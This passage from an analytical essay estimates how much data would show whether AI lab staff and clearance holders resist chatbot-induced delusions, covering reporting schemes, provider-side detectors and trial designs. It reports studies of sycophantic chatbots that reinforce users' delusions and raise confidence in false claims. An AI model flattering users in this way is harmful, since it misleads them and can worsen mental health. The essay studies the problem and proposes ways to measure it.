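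| Yearly rate to rule out | Person-years with no cases | Person-years with one case | Time for staff of OpenAI and Anthropic | Time for US clearance holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,000 (Alexander, loose) | 24,000 | 38,000 | 1.8 years | 2.4 days |
| 1 in 22,000 (no known risk factors) | 66,000 | 104,000 | 5.1 years | 6.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 (Alexander, strict) | 300,000 | 474,000 | 23 years | 30 days |

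The time estimates for the labs are optimistic, because many of OpenAI's planned hires are in sales and other jobs that may give no access to anything critical. If only a quarter of the 13,000 have such access, ruling out even the loose rate would take more than seven years. By then the staff would have used many generations of chatbots, and the result would average over products that no longer existed.

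There are enough clearance holders for any of these tests. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives a total of 4.2 million for 2019, though that count may be somewhat out of date. The difficulty is noticing cases. If a study detects only a fraction *s* of them, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). If it detects one case in ten, ruling out a rate of 1 in 8,000 takes 240,000 person-years instead of 24,000.

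Showing that insiders have a lower risk than the public takes more data than setting an upper bound on their risk. If insiders have half the public's risk, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs enough people that about 25 cases would occur at the public's rate. At a rate of 1 in 8,000 a year, that is 200,000 person-years, or 15 years of observing everyone at both companies. This calculation assumes that researchers already know the public's rate exactly.

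Even finding an annual rate as low as 1 in 100,000 would settle only part of the dispute, since that would still mean about 37 cases a year among clearance holders.

### Reporting schemes

Several existing or proposed schemes could collect cases continuously. Doctors and patients in Britain report side effects through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, which *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends adapting to cover mental health harms from AI. It also calls for rules requiring AI companies to report incidents. RAND's *Manipulating Minds* recommends that mental health and primary care providers ask patients about recent or heavy chatbot use, and that developers publish how often their models reinforce delusions in safety tests.

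None of these proposals would reveal much about insiders unless the forms also recorded occupation. RAND expects questions from doctors to show the scale of the problem in "certain vulnerable populations", the groups that screening is meant to exclude. The British charity Mind launched a year-long commission on AI and mental health in 2026, but it also focuses on vulnerable people and society at large.

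The simplest way to track cases among cleared staff would be for the security officers who already receive reports of worrying behavior to record whether a chatbot seemed to play a part. An agency could publish yearly totals without describing anyone. The totals would miss cases that colleagues fail to report, as colleagues failed to do at Bangor. Labs could do the same, but they have a commercial reason not to publish the results, so an outside body would probably have to collect them.

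A count of reports gives no rate unless we know how many cases go unreported. Two independent reporting schemes can provide an estimate. Suppose managers report 12 cases, clinicians report 10, and 4 people appear on both lists. The managers have found 4 of the clinicians' 10 cases, or 40 percent. If they found the same share of all cases, the total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. This method, called capture–recapture, would also supply the fraction *s* in the formula above. It underestimates the total when conspicuous people end up on both lists and quiet people, who are the most likely to keep their access, end up on neither.

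### Data from chatbot providers

AI companies can see conversations that doctors and colleagues never hear about. A provider could run an automatic detector on a sample of them and publish how many workplace and consumer users show signs of delusion. It should count users as well as conversations, since one user can have many conversations.

A low rate in workplace accounts would be only weak evidence for the skeptics, because employees know that their employer may be able to read those accounts. An engineer who thinks a chatbot is a trapped person may prefer to discuss this at home. It would be more useful to follow the same people across their work and personal accounts, with their consent, but people who are hiding a belief from their employer are unlikely to volunteer.

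Detector errors would also distort the comparison. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 1,000 consumer conversations and 1 in 10,000 workplace conversations are delusional. The detector catches 80 percent of these but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. It would flag about 1.8 per 1,000 consumer conversations and 1.08 per 1,000 workplace ones, so a tenfold difference would look like a 1.7-fold one. Real detectors may be much less accurate. Moore and colleagues' detector for *DelusionEval* agreed with human raters only 78 percent of the time.

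A detector would be harder to use at AI labs because part of their work is to test how models respond to deluded people. It would have flagged many of the conversations that Moore and colleagues replayed, for example. A lab would have to exclude such tests without also excluding the chats of an employee who had begun to believe what they typed.

To protect privacy, the company could publish only totals for large groups and add random noise to each, so that nobody could work out whether a particular person was counted. This would work for broad categories such as all government accounts. In a single lab with an expected 0.6 cases a year, even a little noise would obscure the true count, and without noise colleagues might guess who the person was.

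### Trials with harmless false claims

All of these designs observe what happens without controlling it. A randomized trial could test whether chatbots affect experts and laypeople differently, but nobody can ethically try to make people delusional. Researchers could instead measure how much a chatbot raises people's confidence in false claims that do no harm, such as an invented origin for a common phrase. A trial might go as follows:

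1. Researchers recruit experts, such as AI engineers or intelligence analysts, and laypeople of similar age, education and chatbot use. They exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or mania.
2. Everyone rates their confidence in a list of true and false claims, some within the experts' field and some outside it.
3. Researchers randomly assign them to a sycophantic chatbot, a more neutral one, or no chatbot.
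4. Participants rate the claims again afterward and once more some weeks later.
5. Researchers tell them which claims were false and why the study used them, and check that they have dropped the false ones.

If the sycophantic chatbot made laypeople more confident in false claims but did not do the same to experts, even on topics outside their field, that would be good evidence that expertise protects people generally. Protection only within their field would be less reassuring, because the delusions in the reported cases often lay outside the user's field.

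Researchers can estimate the sample size they need from Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing experiment, in which GPT-5.1's default behavior raised confidence by an average of 5.4 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 22.7. If confidence rose by 5.4 points in laypeople and not at all in experts, the trial would need about 280 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If expertise only halved the effect, the trial would need about 1,100 experts. That would be more than a fifth of Anthropic's staff, so researchers would have to recruit from several organizations.

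Their experiment also shows how dropout can distort the result. Sixteen percent of participants who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Most people enjoy being right, so participants who are contradicted may be more likely to leave a trial, and the remaining groups would then contain different kinds of people.

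Studies should measure whether confidence rises in correct beliefs and falls in wrong ones. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a trial with novices, scored confidence as positive when the belief was correct and negative when it was wrong. The less sycophantic chatbot turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones. A score like this distinguishes people misled by a chatbot from people who become more confident because they have learned something.

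A single session would probably be too short, since even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. A trial lasting several weeks would be more realistic, but it would give participants more time to build on a false claim. Researchers would therefore need to monitor them and stop the trial early if anyone became preoccupied.

### Whether such trials measure the right thing

The biggest doubt about these trials is whether a small shift in confidence about a harmless claim has anything to do with delusion. Even short experiments on sycophancy have produced conflicting results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it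 was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning. But talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

The likely reason is that the chatbot also supplied useful information. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but the chatbot still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

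Batista and Griffiths's default chatbot, by contrast, made people surer of their guesses. Both results can be correct, since the tasks and measures differed. But someone relying on the number puzzle would conclude that people are more susceptible than someone relying on the 30 decisions would. In the second experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others. By that measure frequent users look safest, yet many of the people in the reported delusion cases used chatbots for hours a day.

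Before testing experts, researchers should check that their measure distinguishes people who have had a delusional spiral from people who have not. They could give it to users who have recovered from one and to equally heavy users who never had one. If both groups score the same, the measure probably reflects ordinary suggestibility, and a good score from an engineer would not be evidence of protection against delusion.

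Mehta and colleagues had chat logs from 19 people who had consented to the research, many of whom had been deluded. With 19 people in each group, a study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, while detecting half a standard deviation would take about 63 people per group. The Human Line Project's form produced 46 first-hand reports of clear delusions. The researchers who analyzed them received no contact details, so the organization would have to pass on invitations. Recovered users should not have to talk to a sycophantic chatbot, so they would need a gentler procedure, perhaps with fixed messages and a clinician present.

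A difference between the groups would still be hard to interpret. Someone who lost a job because of a chatbot-fostered delusion may distrust everything a chatbot writes and do unusually well on the test. Testing people before they become ill would avoid this problem, but at a rate of 1 case in 8,000 people a year, researchers would have to test about half a million people and follow them for a year to get 63 cases. Only the companies that run the chatbots could easily reach that many people.

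Even a measure that passed would not identify vulnerable individuals. Suppose that people who later spiral score one standard deviation higher on average than everyone else. The top 5 percent of scorers would then include about a quarter of future cases. People in that group would have about five times the average risk, or about 1 in 1,500 a year at Alexander's loose rate. A lab could use such a measure to compare engineers with the public, but if it screened out the top 5 percent, it would reject about 1,500 applicants for each case it prevented in a year.
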